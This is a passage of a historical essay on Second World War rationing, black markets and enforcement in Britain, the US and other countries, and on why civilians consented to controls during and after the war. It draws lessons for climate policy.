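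Some people sold their clothing coupons to dealers. John Basnett, a jazz trumpeter, told the BBC that he used to buy women's coupons in pubs at lunchtime for sixpence or a shilling each. He resold them in richer districts for three shillings or three and six, and made a good living from it for a year or more. At his prices, the eleven coupons needed for a dress brought the seller between 5s. 6d. and 11s. The buyer paid between 33s. and 38s. 6d. for them, on top of the price of the dress. Basnett kept at least two-thirds of the coupon money.

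Other dealers worked on a larger scale. In February 1942 a detective heard a man named Glazier discussing coupon prices by the thousand in a London hotel, according to evidence held in the National Archives. A thousand coupons was the yearly allowance of about fifteen people. Coupons on the black market came from thieves and forgers as well as from hard-up mothers.

Roodhouse (2007) explained in *Memorandum submitted to the Environmental Audit Select Committee* that people who sold their own coupons saw nothing wrong in it, because they felt entitled to use their ration as they liked and did not think they were depriving anyone else. They were nearly right, although selling a coupon that would have gone unused added to the demand for scarce cloth. The police could not stop the trade, and their failure brought the law into contempt. Some critics at the time thought the government should have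 legalised it.

### What British prosecutions measure

The Ministry of Food took tens of thousands of cases to court. Ministers gave Parliament the following totals (Hansard 1941, 1942, 1943, 1951).

| Period | Food cases |
|---|---|
| October 1940 to September 1941 | 25,219 prosecutions, of which 23,704 succeeded |
| September 1939 to December 1941 | 39,927 prosecutions |
| 1942 | 15,188 people prosecuted; 31,397 successful prosecutions |
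| 1940 to 1942 | 73,705 charges |
| 1948 to 1950 | 24,526 people prosecuted on 66,114 charges |

Serious crime was rarer than these numbers suggest. In 1942 the ministry won about two cases for every person it prosecuted. When an MP asked how many of the 39,927 prosecutions concerned the black market, the junior food minister said that it was impracticable to separate them, but that most were for minor offences and some resulted from inexperience or a shortage of staff. By the end of January 1942, only three of the ministry's prosecutions had led to prison sentences of more than six months, according to Hansard.

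The same numbers also leave out many offences. A butcher who slipped a regular customer two extra sausages had no reason to report it, and neither did the customer. The ministry's success rate of 94 percent shows that it chose cases it could prove, not that it caught most offenders. The totals exclude offences involving clothing coupons and petrol, which other departments controlled.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The ministry brought almost as many charges a year in 1948–50 as in 1940–42. Shopkeepers may have kept breaking the rules at about the same rate, or fewer may have broken them while inspectors got better at catching those who did.

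### How far people held back

Roodhouse argues in *Black Market Britain* (2013) that the British showed self-restraint even when they broke the law. Goods were short, the regulations had gaps and enforcement was haphazard, yet people evaded the rules much less than they could have. His best evidence is that a large surplus of unused coupons always remained in circulation. If Basnett's prices were typical, each spare clothing coupon was worth at least sixpence, which means that many people were passing up easy money. Some may have feared being caught or not known a buyer, but buyers were probably not hard to find in a factory or a pub.

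Historians have often explained this restraint by patriotism and respect for the law. Roodhouse objects that support for rationing stayed high after the war, and that respect for the law is too vague an explanation. He thinks the idea of fair shares mattered more. Few people could bring themselves to reject it, so those who bought extra goods had to persuade themselves that they were entitled to them. A man with a heavy job could justify some extra meat this way, but hardly a large quantity.

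People also judged some offences more harshly than others. They spoke of "grey" and even "dirty white" markets as well as black ones. Many tolerated a neighbour who took coal from a slagheap, provided he did not steal from other neighbours or take materials needed for the war. They were less forgiving of anyone who made a profit. Evasion varied from place to place, and Roodhouse names Northern Ireland and Romford in Essex as notorious centres.

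Historians have no reliable measure of Britain's total illegal trade. Roodhouse calls it "socially significant but economically unimportant". In *Black Market Britain*, a review of Roodhouse's book, Naylor (2015) suspects that this is right but doubts that Roodhouse can prove it, because he never settles where the grey market ends and the black market begins. Drawing the line elsewhere might show that illegal trade was economically important. Naylor would judge its importance by how much it took from the war effort. In *Austerity in Britain*, Zweiniger-Bargielowska describes black markets that were at times extensive.

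Naylor's criticism weakens the claim about the size of the trade more than the claim about restraint, because the unused coupons are evidence that people held back, however one defines grey and black markets.

### American enforcement

The American enforcement records are fuller. The Office of Price Administration's *Twenty-Second Quarterly Report for the Period Ended May 31, 1947* (1947) lists every type of action the agency took from 1942 against people who broke its price, rent and rationing rules.

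| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims for up to three times the overcharge, settled or taken to court | 100,469 |
| Suits for an injunction | 78,081 |
| Proceedings to suspend a firm from dealing in controlled goods | 52,297 |
| Revocations by district offices | 20,758 |
| Criminal prosecutions | 19,126 |
| Other | 9,993 |
| **Total** | **280,724** |

Few offenders went to prison. Federal courts convicted 11,600 people and jailed 2,970 of them. That is about one prison term for every hundred actions in the table. The rest of those convicted received fines, probation or suspended sentences.

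The Independent Institute gives a lower total of 259,966 actions. It cites an estimate that the agency charged one business in fifteen with illegal dealing and warned one in five. The agency's investigators ranged in number from 2,000 to 5,000. Housewives also broke the law by swapping, giving away or selling ration stamps, but most of the agency's actions were of kinds used against sellers, so the official figures mainly reflect how businesses behaved.

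The sociologist Marshall Clinard treated black-market dealing as ordinary business crime. According to Bernstein's (1952) review of his book *The Black Market*, Clinard connected it to Edwin Sutherland's theory of "differential association", which holds that people learn to break the law from those around them. A wholesaler, for example, might learn both the methods and the excuses from others in his trade. If the theory is right, evasion would tend to spread once it became common in a trade, which fits the idea of conditional consent.

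Only 7 percent of the agency's actions were criminal prosecutions, so the amount of crime depends heavily on how one defines it. Hartung (1950), in *White-Collar Offenses in the Wholesale Meat Industry in Detroit*, argued that violations were crimes even when the government handled them in civil proceedings. By that standard, black-market dealing was "probably among the most common forms of crime" in wartime America, as the American Historical Association's *Is a Crime Wave Coming?* (1946) put it.

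### Illegal meat

Meat was one of the hardest goods to control. Rockoff describes a hidden supply chain that ran from farms through illegal slaughterhouses to wholesalers and restaurants. Shoppers could buy meat without ration points at "meat easies", named after the speakeasies of Prohibition. Other dealers cheated less openly by giving short weight, selling poor cuts as better ones or making customers buy something unpopular along with the meat they wanted.

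The price rules put law-abiding slaughterers at a disadvantage. The government had fixed the price of meat, but until January 1945 it set no firm ceiling on the price of each live animal. In the second half of 1944, the best cattle in Chicago cost more than slaughterers could legally recover from the beef, even with a subsidy. Slaughterers who planned to sell illegally could outbid those who obeyed the law. Inspectors also had trouble tracking the animals, since nearly a quarter of the livestock that Midwestern farmers sold before the war had never passed through a market.

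The Office of Price Administration told Congress in *Progress in Meat Distribution and Black Market Enforcement* (1945) that it had made smaller slaughterers register and keep to quotas. It also took action against customers. The La Crosse Public Library records that in May 1945 officials charged 71 people in Wisconsin with acquiring more than 8,000 pounds of meat without giving up ration points. That was about 113 pounds each, or almost nine months' supply for an average civilian.

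Rockoff finds that the illegal meat trade grew as the war went on and undermined support for controls, well before the meat shortage of 1946. The loss of support probably also increased the illegal trade, because people who had lost faith in the controls had less reason to obey them.

### Forced uptrading

Some businesses avoided price control without charging more than the legal price. Manufacturers usually earned the smallest margins on their cheapest goods. When customers would buy whatever was available, a manufacturer could drop the cheap lines and use the same cloth or steel for more expensive ones. Officials called this "forced uptrading", and Rockoff considers it perhaps the greatest problem price controllers faced.

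Suppose a firm sells shirts at $2 and $4, then stops making the $2 shirts. A family that used to buy them must pay twice as much, although the price of the $4 shirt has not changed. Low-income families complained that they were being pushed into buying goods they did not want, but a firm that did this had not overcharged anyone, so it could not be prosecuted.

The Office of Price Administration tried two remedies for clothing. It forbade manufacturers to sell any type of garment for more than the highest price they had charged for that type in March 1942. The court that heard challenges to price controls upheld this rule, but the rule could not make a firm continue its cheap lines. The agency therefore also required manufacturers to keep their average price for each type of garment at or below an earlier level, usually that of 1943. The firm in the example would have had to bring its average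 down to $3, most likely by making cheap shirts again. In May 1947 the same court ruled that this requirement controlled production, which was beyond the agency's powers. By then the government had lifted most price controls.

### Strikes

Rockoff describes the American war economy as a bargain in which unions promised not to strike, employers promised not to lock workers out, and the government controlled prices and wages. A strike was therefore a sign that some workers no longer accepted the terms.

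In the debate over British wartime morale, Calder cited strikes and Mackay cited a fall in the days lost to them. Neither is direct evidence about rationing, because workers could strike over pay while accepting their rations, or stay at work while resenting them. Absenteeism is even harder to interpret, because a worker who missed a shift might have been protesting, ill, exhausted or queueing for food.

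### When people kept to the rules

Roodhouse describes British support for rationing as wide but shallow, because many people trusted the government's judgement without understanding the economic case. He argues that the government had to ensure everyone could get the full ration to keep that support. In the United States, by contrast, meat, butter and petrol at times disappeared from local shops. Customers who had enough points but could find no meat at the butcher's had a reason to try a "meat easy", an illegal meat seller.

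People also needed to see offenders punished, especially rich ones. The courts jailed Ivor Novello, a famous composer and actor, for misusing petrol. He had claimed that driving to London to direct his musicals was vital war work. Newspapers covered the case widely, and even other performers generally approved of his punishment. Lady Astor also broke the rationing rules, although she told the Commons in 1942 that the black market would disappear if honest people stopped buying from it.

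Publicising convictions carried a risk, because people were less willing to comply if they thought many others were cheating. In a 1941 newspaper advertisement, *Food Facts No. 53*, the Ministry of Food announced 22,356 convictions and promised to put crooked dealers out of business. The figure might have reassured readers, or made them wonder how many more offenders had not been caught.

Roodhouse finds that between 1942 and 1944, harsh sentences for technical offences and undercover inspections for minor ones threatened support for food rationing. Some inspectors posed as customers and tempted shopkeepers to break the law. The home secretary made light of a call by Sir Waldron Smithers, who chaired his local magistrates' bench, for black marketeers to be hanged, flogged, imprisoned, stripped of their property and deprived of citizenship.

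Finally, people had to think the rule was fair, which did not always mean equal treatment. Motorists in rural areas received enough extra petrol for one shopping trip and one drive to church a week. Most people saw no such justification for the ban on selling spare coupons, and the police could not enforce it.

No wartime government tested these conditions separately, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. The case for fair rules is probably the strongest, because people who broke the rule on coupons often respected other rules. A woman who sold her coupons in the pub might still be furious with a grocer who kept butter under the counter for his friends.

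## Comparisons between countries: fairness, coercion and hunger

British civilians had several reasons to accept rationing. According to Krznaric, they believed Germany was a real threat, feared shortages, thought the shares were fair and expected the controls to end with the war. Because these reasons all applied at once, British evidence alone cannot separate their effects. But almost every country in the war rationed food, and many did so without equal shares, without a trusted government or without enough to eat.

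Most of the figures below come from a VoxEU column on wartime famines.

| Country | Calories per person per day |
|---|---|
| Britain | about 3,000 throughout the war |
| Germany | about 3,000 throughout the war |
| Belgium, Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Finland | 2,300–2,800 |
| Soviet Union | 2,555 in 1942–43; 2,810 in 1944 |
| Italy | 2,600 before the war; 1,900 by 1944 |
| Japan | 2,000 before Pearl Harbor; 1,900 in 1944; 1,680 by the end of the war |
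| France | 1,180 from rations, 1941–44 |

The Soviet estimates come from ryankes.eu's *Economic state of USSR 1942 1943* (2020), a set of personal study notes, and are the least reliable in the table. The French figure covers only what the ration supplied, so people who could buy food elsewhere ate more.

### When people consent

In *A State of Trust*, the American political scientist Margaret Levi (1996) argues that citizens willingly pay taxes and submit to conscription if they believe that the government will keep its promises, that its procedures are fair, and that the government and other citizens will return their trust. A government can show that it is fair by applying the same rules to everyone, setting up impartial courts and involving citizens in its decisions.

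A government can also punish people who don't comply. In Levi's theory, some coercion supports consent, because people who are willing to do their share don't want others to take advantage of them. In Australia in the 1970s, evidence of widespread tax evasion weakened compliance and led to tax revolts. Prime Minister Bob Hawke later rebuilt support by renegotiating tax policy at what amounted to a small constitutional convention.

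Canada provides the best wartime test of the theory, because two groups of citizens faced the same demand from the same government. Levi (2022) recounts in *Trustworthy Government* that English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers for both world wars, while almost no French speakers did. French speakers generally believed that the federal government had broken its promises of bilingual education. They also thought the constitution allowed conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada, and worried that officers would give orders in English, which some of them didn't understand. Since English speakers were the majority, French speakers knew they would lose any vote that divided the two groups.

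This is good evidence that trust matters, since the war and the law were the same for both groups. But French speakers may also have felt less attached to Britain, which would have made them reluctant to fight even for a government they trusted.

### Germany: plenty at home, plunder abroad

The Nazi government had learned from the First World War that hunger could turn civilians against a war, and it took care to keep Germans fed. In April 1943 a British minister gave Parliament these estimates of an ordinary adult's weekly rations, in ounces (Hansard, *Enemy and Enemy Occupied Countries (Food)*).

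| | Bread | Meat | Fats | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 80 | 12½ | 7 | 8 |
| Netherlands | 63 | 4½ | 5 | 9 |
| Belgium | 55 | 7½ | 3 | 8 |
| France (towns) | 68 | 4½ | 2½ | 4½ |

The minister added that Germans could always get their rations. A German who did very heavy work received 33½ ounces of meat and twice the ordinary bread ration, whereas British miners received about the same amount of meat as clerks.

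Race affected rations even more than work did. In the parts of Poland that Germany had annexed, Jews and most Poles received about half as much food as Germans, and Jews in the ghettos received starvation rations. According to the wartime JTA news report *Jews in Nazi Europe Receive Only Twenty Percent of Diet Needed*, Jewish forced labourers in mines and quarries got none of the extra food that other workers received for heavy labour. Arms factories gave other workers, but not Jewish workers, milk as an antidote to metal poisoning.

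Much of the food came from conquered countries. Hermann Göring, who directed the German war economy, announced higher rations at home and boasted, "We are feeding our entire army from the occupied territories." Gluckstein, who quotes him in a review of a book by the historian Götz Aly, reports that plunder increased Germany's grain supplies by 10 percent and its meat supplies by 12 percent. Soldiers also sent food home. *It Never Occurred to Them*, in the London Review of Books, describes how the future novelist Heinrich Böll posted butter from the Crimea, and later chocolate and soap from a Ukrainian bazaar.

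In *Hitler's Beneficiaries*, Aly argues that plunder bought the German people's consent. He calculates that foreigners and Jews paid 70 percent of the cost of the war, businesses and richer Germans 20 percent, and ordinary Germans 10 percent. In *Solicitous dictatorship*, the economic historian Adam Tooze puts the foreign contribution at about 25 percent and cites a later estimate of 28 percent.

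Aly and Tooze disagree mainly about borrowing. The German government borrowed heavily from its own citizens and planned to make conquered peoples repay the debt after the war, so Aly did not count these loans as a burden on Germans. Tooze replies that a country cannot fight with goods it has not yet produced. Steel used for a tank in 1943 could not also be used for a house, whoever was supposed to repay the loan later. Germans therefore gave up housing and consumer goods during the war. Tooze estimates that they bore almost three-quarters of the cost.

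Tooze's argument is convincing, and it means that the German government did demand large sacrifices. Plunder could still have helped to win consent, because it supplied food, which people would have missed more than new houses.

It is harder to establish how willingly Germans accepted the system. Weinreb (2012) writes that they remembered eating well under Hitler, particularly compared with the hungry years of Allied occupation. British nutritionists recommended copying Nazi methods of distributing food. But she adds that food was one of the most common causes of unrest. In Austria, which Germany had annexed in 1938, police sometimes had to intervene when housewives protested about shortages, according to a student paper, *Wartime Rationing During World War II and the Effect of Public Opinion* (2010). History Revealed's *The stomach for the fight* concludes that Nazi food policy widened class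 divisions, although the regime had promised a classless society.

An ordinary German's ration also fell, from 2,570 calories a day to 2,078 in the winter of 1942–43 and 1,670 in the winter of 1944–45, according to the military history page *Verpflegung des Soldaten (Rations of Wehrmacht Soldiers)*. Average consumption nationally was higher, partly because heavy workers received much larger rations.

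Tooze finds that the Nazi regime created a sense of solidarity among "racial comrades" in Germany while starving other people. This is hard to reconcile with the view that civilians will accept rationing only if it is fair to everyone. Many Germans may have cared about fairness, but only among those they regarded as their own people.

### The Soviet Union: food as a reward for work

The Soviet government had far less food to distribute. By November 1942 German forces held territory where 42 percent of the population had lived before the war, and the number of farm workers had fallen by half since 1940. Haynes, in *The USSR Home Front and World War II*, summarises the findings of Wendy Goldman and Donald Filtzer's *Hunger and War* (2015) and *Fortress Dark and Stern* (2021). Officials set up a complicated rationing system that mainly fed the towns, largely on bread and potatoes. Malnutrition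 and scurvy were common far beyond the besieged city of Leningrad.

Workers depended on their workplace for much of their food. Managers could cut the ration of anyone who missed a production target, which weakened the worker and made missing the next target more likely. Some managers took food for themselves and ate in privileged canteens, while others diverted supplies to starving employees. Theft was widespread. One young woman in a cotton factory soaked her clothes in cotton oil so that her little brother and other relatives could suck it out when she came home.

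The government also drafted some 15 million people for work on the home front. The new workers often found terrible housing and too little food, and huge numbers tried to leave. By one estimate that Goldman and Filtzer quote, the economy in 1943 received just over half of the workers the state had mobilised. Even the defence industries received 30 percent fewer than planned.

Levi prefers to judge trust by what people do rather than what they tell interviewers, and this flight from work is remarkable in a dictatorship at war. It is strong evidence that harsh labour laws could not secure compliance by themselves, but weaker evidence that workers opposed the war, because people who were hungry and sleeping beside their machines could want to go home and still hate the Germans.

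According to the VoxEU column, the Soviet government kept the country going with brutal coercion, but also with largely successful efforts to feed people and control disease. Canteens served some 16 billion meals in 1943. Even so, at least a million people died of hunger in the unoccupied part of the country, most of them in Leningrad. In the occupied part, famine and starvation killed about 7 million Soviet citizens, including prisoners of war.

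The Soviet Union faced a more visible threat than Britain did, and its people had less choice. Those who endured these conditions knew that a German victory could be even worse. Their endurance is therefore poor evidence of what citizens would accept to prevent a slower and less certain danger.

### Japan: a ration that lost its value

Japanese officials kept the basic ration nominally unchanged until very near the end of the war. The ration for an ordinary adult was 2.3 *go* of rice a day, a little over 1.7 cups, which provided 1,158 calories. But officials replaced more and more of the rice with wheat, barley, soybeans and potatoes. The rice available per person fell from 153 to 119 kilograms a year, and the amount of fish fell by half.

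People in Japan avoided famine during the war, but not malnutrition. Beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1, became much more common, as did tuberculosis, and children grew less. Some workers received extra rations for much of the war, but as supplies deteriorated, people relied more and more on the black market. According to the VoxEU column, civilian morale was already very low by the time the United States decided to use atomic bombs.

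In both Japan and Germany, the prospect of victory faded just as food ran short, so neither case can separate the effect of hunger on morale from that of approaching defeat.

### Occupied Europe and Bengal

In occupied France, the ration was too small to live on, and many people used the black market. In Britain, by contrast, Roodhouse found that many people left spare coupons unsold. British shoppers who bought extra butter wanted a better diet, but French shoppers might have needed the food to stay healthy, and they had less reason to respect rules that served an occupying power.

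Greece suffered much more. Germany occupied it in 1941 while the Allies blockaded it, and about 300,000 people, 5 percent of the population, died in the resulting famine. Greeks traded clothes, household goods, medicines and sex for food. In central Poland, the official ration was 700 to 800 calories a day, according to a wartime report available from the National Academies Press. Black markets flourished there too, but many people earned too little to buy anything from them.

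The Allies also failed to protect people outside their own countries. In Bengal, then part of British India, about 2.1 million people, roughly 3 percent of the population, died in the famine of 1943–44. The economist Amartya Sen made it a famous example of a famine without an overall shortage of food, in which many people could no longer afford what was available. The VoxEU column instead calls it a war famine caused by a real shortage. Its best evidence is that officials who searched for hoarded food in the autumn of 1943 found almost none.

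Under either explanation, the British government did not give its subjects in Bengal the security it gave people at home. Censors kept the British public from learning how serious the famine was, so voters who believed in fair shares could not easily demand them for Bengalis. Concluding that British households were eating Bengal's food would require further evidence about where the missing food went.

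Famine killed at least as many people in the war as fighting did, and most of its victims lived under governments that did not answer to them. Germany fed its civilians partly by taking food from others. Britain blockaded Greece, and British and Soviet troops requisitioned supplies in Iran, where disease and hunger followed. Some of the burden of the war therefore fell on people outside the home fronts that climate writers admire.

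### Conscription and taxes on the rich

Countries that fought mass wars taxed their own rich more heavily. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* (2015) compared income taxes in twenty countries between 1800 and 2013. It focused on wars for which a country put at least 2 percent of its population in the armed forces (Russell Sage Foundation, *The Conscription of Wealth*). After allowing for other differences between countries and periods, Scheve and Stasavage found that mass mobilisation was associated with a rise of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top rate of income tax.

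The change was largest in the First World War. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, reports that between 1913 and 1920 the average top tax rate rose from 4 to 63 percent in countries that mobilised and from 10 to 17 percent in those that did not. The gap was smaller in the Second World War because rates were already high and countries that stayed out of the war raised them too.

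British figures that Scheve and Stasavage reproduce cover all taxes, including those on goods, as a share of income.

| Annual income | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £500 | 5.6% | 18.4% |
| £1,000 | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 56.7% | 90.7% |

Everyone paid more tax, but someone with an income of £50,000 a year kept less than a tenth of it in 1941. Rationing alone could not have made incomes more equal in this way, since it limited what rich people could buy without reducing their incomes.

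Scheve and Stasavage attribute the increases to a demand for equal sacrifice. The state was forcing young men to risk their lives while some people at home made large profits, so higher taxes on the rich seemed a fair way to compensate. In Canada, the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. After the government announced conscription in May, unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth" as well, and the government introduced an income tax in July. In the British Parliament, such compensatory arguments rose from less than 6 percent of claims about tax fairness before the First World War to 62 percent during it.

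If voters' sense of fairness drove the increases, they should have been larger in democracies. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's calculations, mobilisation added about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and only about 1 point elsewhere. In another, the difference is much smaller and could be due to chance.

Hemel doubts that fairness is the whole explanation, because if soldiers were making the greatest sacrifice, everyone who stayed at home owed them something, not only the rich. He suggests that poorer people also had more bargaining power, because the government needed their sons for the army. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) add that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

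Governments also needed money, but Scheve and Stasavage point out that the countries in the worst financial trouble did not tax the rich most. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) tested the fairness explanation by mapping the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers who died in the First World War. All constituencies shared the same national debt, but some lost many more men than others. For each extra percentage point of local conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote in elections between 1918 and 1935. MPs from constituencies with heavier losses, including Conservatives, were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes.

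Tchaouchev accepts that the need for money probably mattered too, but his results are still the best evidence here that wartime losses created a separate demand for fairness. They concern what voters asked of the rich, and do not show that the rich consented.

### Which conditions mattered

The clearest difference between the rationing systems that succeeded and those that failed was a reliable supply of food. Britain and Germany could generally provide the ration they promised, while France and Greece could not. Occupation complicates the comparison, because the French and Greeks were hungry and also had little reason to trust the authorities. The Soviet case offers some evidence that hunger undermined compliance even without a foreign occupier. Soviet workers were fighting off an invasion under their own government, yet many still stole food or ran away from work.

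Canada's experience suggests that trust mattered even where people had plenty to eat. People may have needed to see a threat before they would consent to rationing, but this cannot explain why rationing worked in some countries and failed in others, since nearly all of them faced an enemy.

Equal shares are the hardest condition to judge. Germany kept order without offering them to everyone, but it was also a dictatorship that punished dissent. A woman queuing quietly outside a Berlin bakery in 1943 might have behaved the same way whether she supported the regime, was satisfied with her ration or was afraid to complain. Levi recognises this problem and advises researchers to study what an act meant to the people involved, but evidence of that is often missing for dictatorships.

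The countries are too few, and differ in too many ways, for anyone to assign a weight to each condition. *Trust as state capacity* (2022) supports Levi's general theory with modern international surveys, in which people who trust their government are more willing to comply. Its results come mostly from peacetime, so in that respect they are closer to climate policy than the wartime evidence is.

### A global problem with unequal blame

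Levi's theory describes a relationship between a government and its citizens. A national government could meet most of her conditions for a carbon ration by keeping its promises, enforcing the rules and consulting the public. There is no world government to do the same between countries. A country that cuts its emissions has no authority to punish one that does not, although the tariffs Randers and Gilding proposed might partly make up for this.

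Countries also differ greatly in how much they have emitted and how much they stand to lose. Wartime solidarity is a discouraging precedent because it so often excluded people in other countries. The German government even strengthened solidarity at home by shifting burdens onto outsiders. Levi hopes that democratic governments can persuade citizens to join a wider "community of fate", in which they recognise how much they depend on people unlike themselves.

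Scheve and Stasavage's compensatory argument may apply better between countries. It holds that those who gained from an unequal burden should pay more, and poorer countries could make the same case against nations that grew rich by burning fossil fuels. But in the war, the people who made this demand could usually vote, and their governments needed them as soldiers. If Hemel is right that bargaining power mattered, large developing countries are in a fairly strong position, because global warming will not stop unless they also cut their emissions. Small, poor countries that emit very little have no such leverage, even though some of them have the most to lose.

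## After victory: how long consent lasted

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the British and American governments lost their main argument for controls, but many of the shortages remained. The following years come close to a test of why people had accepted limits on what they bought. If they had done so only to defeat the enemy, their support should have disappeared after victory. The test is imperfect because, at the same time, soldiers came home, political parties competed for votes again, and Britain lost the American aid on which it had depended.

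### What housewives expected

In May and June 1942, interviewers asked British housewives which wartime food schemes they would like to keep after the war. About 49 percent wanted to keep rationing and 36 percent did not, while 82 percent wanted to keep price control. The Wartime Social Survey's *Food Schemes* breaks the answers down by income.

| | Richest | Upper middle | Lower middle | Poorest | All |
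|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rationing | 50% | 56% | 51% | 43% | 49% |
| End rationing | 40% | 33% | 35% | 37% | 36% |
| Keep price control | 84% | 85% | 86% | 76% | 82% |

Many of the women who wanted to keep rationing said they thought it would be necessary for some time after the war. The 49 percent therefore includes people who wanted rationing for only a few more years, though nobody asked how long they wanted it to last. The poorest group was the least likely to want to keep rationing, mainly because a fifth of them had no opinion.

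Many housewives wanted to keep price control without rationing. This preference is understandable because price control restricts shopkeepers rather than customers. But price control works badly alone when goods are scarce, as the 1941 price freeze had shown.

In its later summary, the Wartime Social Survey stated that the only reason housewives gave for ending rationing was that some rations were too small. The original inquiry had included no question about reasons, so this explanation must have come from elsewhere. The explanation is plausible because small rations were also the main complaint in other surveys that year.

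### How American controls came apart

The American system depended on the unions' promise not to strike. The unions had mostly kept it, despite many unofficial strikes and open defiance by John L. Lewis's mineworkers, but they understood it to last only as long as the war. After victory, car workers, steelworkers, miners, railway workers, oil workers and Hollywood actors went on strike.

According to Rockoff, the unions felt cheated because the government had enforced wage controls strictly while manufacturers had found many ways around price controls. Manufacturers had dropped the cheap lines that union members bought, and the unions argued that the price index, which officials used to decide how large a wage increase to allow, did not properly count this loss. They also wanted a fair share of what companies had earned.

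Officials could end a strike by letting the company raise prices and wages. They were under great pressure to do so, because people had waited years for new cars and refrigerators. But every exception gave other unions and companies a reason to demand the same, and it contradicted the principle of equal sacrifice. Rockoff considers the strikes particularly damaging because they united workers and employers against the controllers. The system quickly collapsed, although many people inside and outside the government had hoped to keep it.

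Food controls ended just as badly. The government had stopped rationing meat in November 1945 but still limited its price. Ranchers could see that the limit would soon end, so they kept their cattle off the market and waited for a better price. The resulting meat shortage angered the public and made price control harder to defend. Some people proposed nationalising the ranches, but most thought this went too far. A temporary control is weakest when sellers expect it to end, because they can profit by waiting.

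In November 1946 the Republicans won back the House of Representatives. The election followed both the strikes and the meat shortage, so the result alone does not show how many votes the Democrats lost because of either one. The voters' anger did not last long enough to stop President Truman, a Democrat, from winning in 1948.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had been deputy head of the Office of Price Administration, later argued that higher taxes and tighter credit would have let the government lift controls gradually without inflation. If he was right, bad policy caused part of the breakdown. But Galbraith did not want controls to become permanent, and doubted that anyone who had administered them did.

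The American case is better evidence about producers than about shoppers. Nearly all rationing ended within about four months of victory, before shoppers had much time to lose patience with it. Price and wage controls failed in 1946, and well-organised groups that expected to gain from decontrol did much to break them.

### Smaller rations in peacetime

Britain provides a much longer test of consent. It had lost about a quarter of its wealth and much of its export trade in the war. When the United States suddenly ended its wartime aid in August 1945, Britain had too few dollars to pay for the food it imported. In February 1946 the government withdrew dried egg from the rations to save dollars. Newspapers described families who were almost undernourished and women in revolt.

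In July the government rationed bread, which it had avoided doing throughout the war. The Spectator (1946) wrote that the food minister, John Strachey, had proved his case in Parliament, but that the country was "rightly sick of restrictions and controls". An opposition speaker in Hansard's *Bread Rationing Order* complained that the hurried scheme would begin in the middle of the summer holidays and save only 7 percent of consumption, by the government's own best estimate.

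A few weeks later Strachey announced that the bread ration, the most unpopular ration of the period, had already saved 109,000 tons of flour, or about 33 percent. The Spectator's *Bread Again* (1946) reported the bakers' reply that traders and housewives had built up large stocks before the scheme began. Later figures support the bakers. Flour deliveries per person in the year to June 1948 were only 6 percent lower than in the year before rationing, according to Hansard (1948).

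Strachey's ministry could also limit bread by restricting how much flour the mills sent out. In a memorandum kept at The National Archives, the writer thought that a limit of about 103,000 tons a week could prevent widespread misuse if the government gave up bread rationing. He expected some people to object that ending rationing would make a bad impression abroad and endanger the Marshall aid that Britain needed from the United States. Bread rationing ended in July 1948. The Gisborne Herald's *Bread Rationing to End in Britain* (1948) reported that the government cut the household milk allowance from 3 pints a week to 2½ on the same day.

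The government made more import cuts in the autumn of 1947, and rations fell again. Shortages eased from 1948, but rising prices replaced them as a grievance. In early 1951, almost six years after Germany's surrender, the meat ration fell to its lowest level ever.

Some of this hardship may have been avoidable. John Singleton, in a review of Zweiniger-Bargielowska's *Austerity in Britain*, points out that the government was spending scarce dollars on American tobacco, which it did not ration, and paying to occupy Palestine and Greece. He concludes that food rationing remained necessary because ministers prioritised tobacco supplies and Britain's position as a world power. The wartime need to ship munitions before butter had been obvious, but the reasons for rationing after the war were harder to explain and open to reasonable disagreement.

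### The campaign against controls

The Conservatives, who had lost heavily in 1945, saw an opportunity in this discontent. Zweiniger-Bargielowska (1994), in *Rationing, austerity and the Conservative party recovery after 1945*, argues that from 1946 they worked to unite voters who disliked rationing and controls. Churchill promised in a 1948 broadcast to "set the people free". The party's women's magazine, *Home Truths*, regularly put the troubles of an average housewife called Winnie Welcome on its front page. Another slogan invited voters to "shiver with Shinwell and starve with Strachey", the ministers responsible for coal and food.

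Lord Woolton, the wartime Minister of Food, chaired the party during much of this campaign. In 1947 the party committed itself to full employment and some central direction of the economy. It also promised to keep the welfare state the government had built, so voters could choose to end rationing without giving up free health care.

Discover Society's *Food austerity from an historical perspective* (2015) suggests that Conservative propaganda may have stirred up the public's weariness. Crowcroft and Theakston (2013), in *The fall of the Attlee Government, 1951*, argue in effect that propaganda works only when it matches people's experience, and the Conservatives had plenty of that experience to draw on. After six years of drab food, half of Britons told Gallup they felt underfed, according to TIME's *Monochrome Menus*.

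Polls regularly put rationing at the top of voters' domestic concerns. The Conservatives led Labour in the polls for most of the period from the second half of 1947 to January 1950, and by 11 points in September 1951. They also gained 989 seats in local elections between 1945 and 1951, according to a count by Zweiniger-Bargielowska cited in *Wartime Rationing During World War II and the Effect of Public Opinion*. But they took no parliamentary seats from Labour at by-elections in those years.

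### Women and the middle classes

During the war, women were slightly keener on rationing than men. In June 1942, 57 percent of women and 50 percent of men approved of it in answer to an open question, according to the Wartime Social Survey's *Food Rationing*. Zweiniger-Bargielowska finds that this reversed after the war, when men tolerated rationing better than women did. Men could often buy an unrationed meal at a works canteen, while their wives did the queuing and cooking and often gave part of their own rations to the family.

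Thurston's undergraduate thesis, *Gendering the Conservative Party's Rise From The Ashes, 1945-51* (2022), reports that a majority of women supported Labour in 1945 but that the Conservatives led among them by 12 points in 1951. Rationing cannot explain all of this, because British women had leaned towards the Conservatives since they first got the vote (Ipsos, *The Gender Gap*, 2001). But that long-standing preference does not explain why so many women moved away from Labour in just six years.

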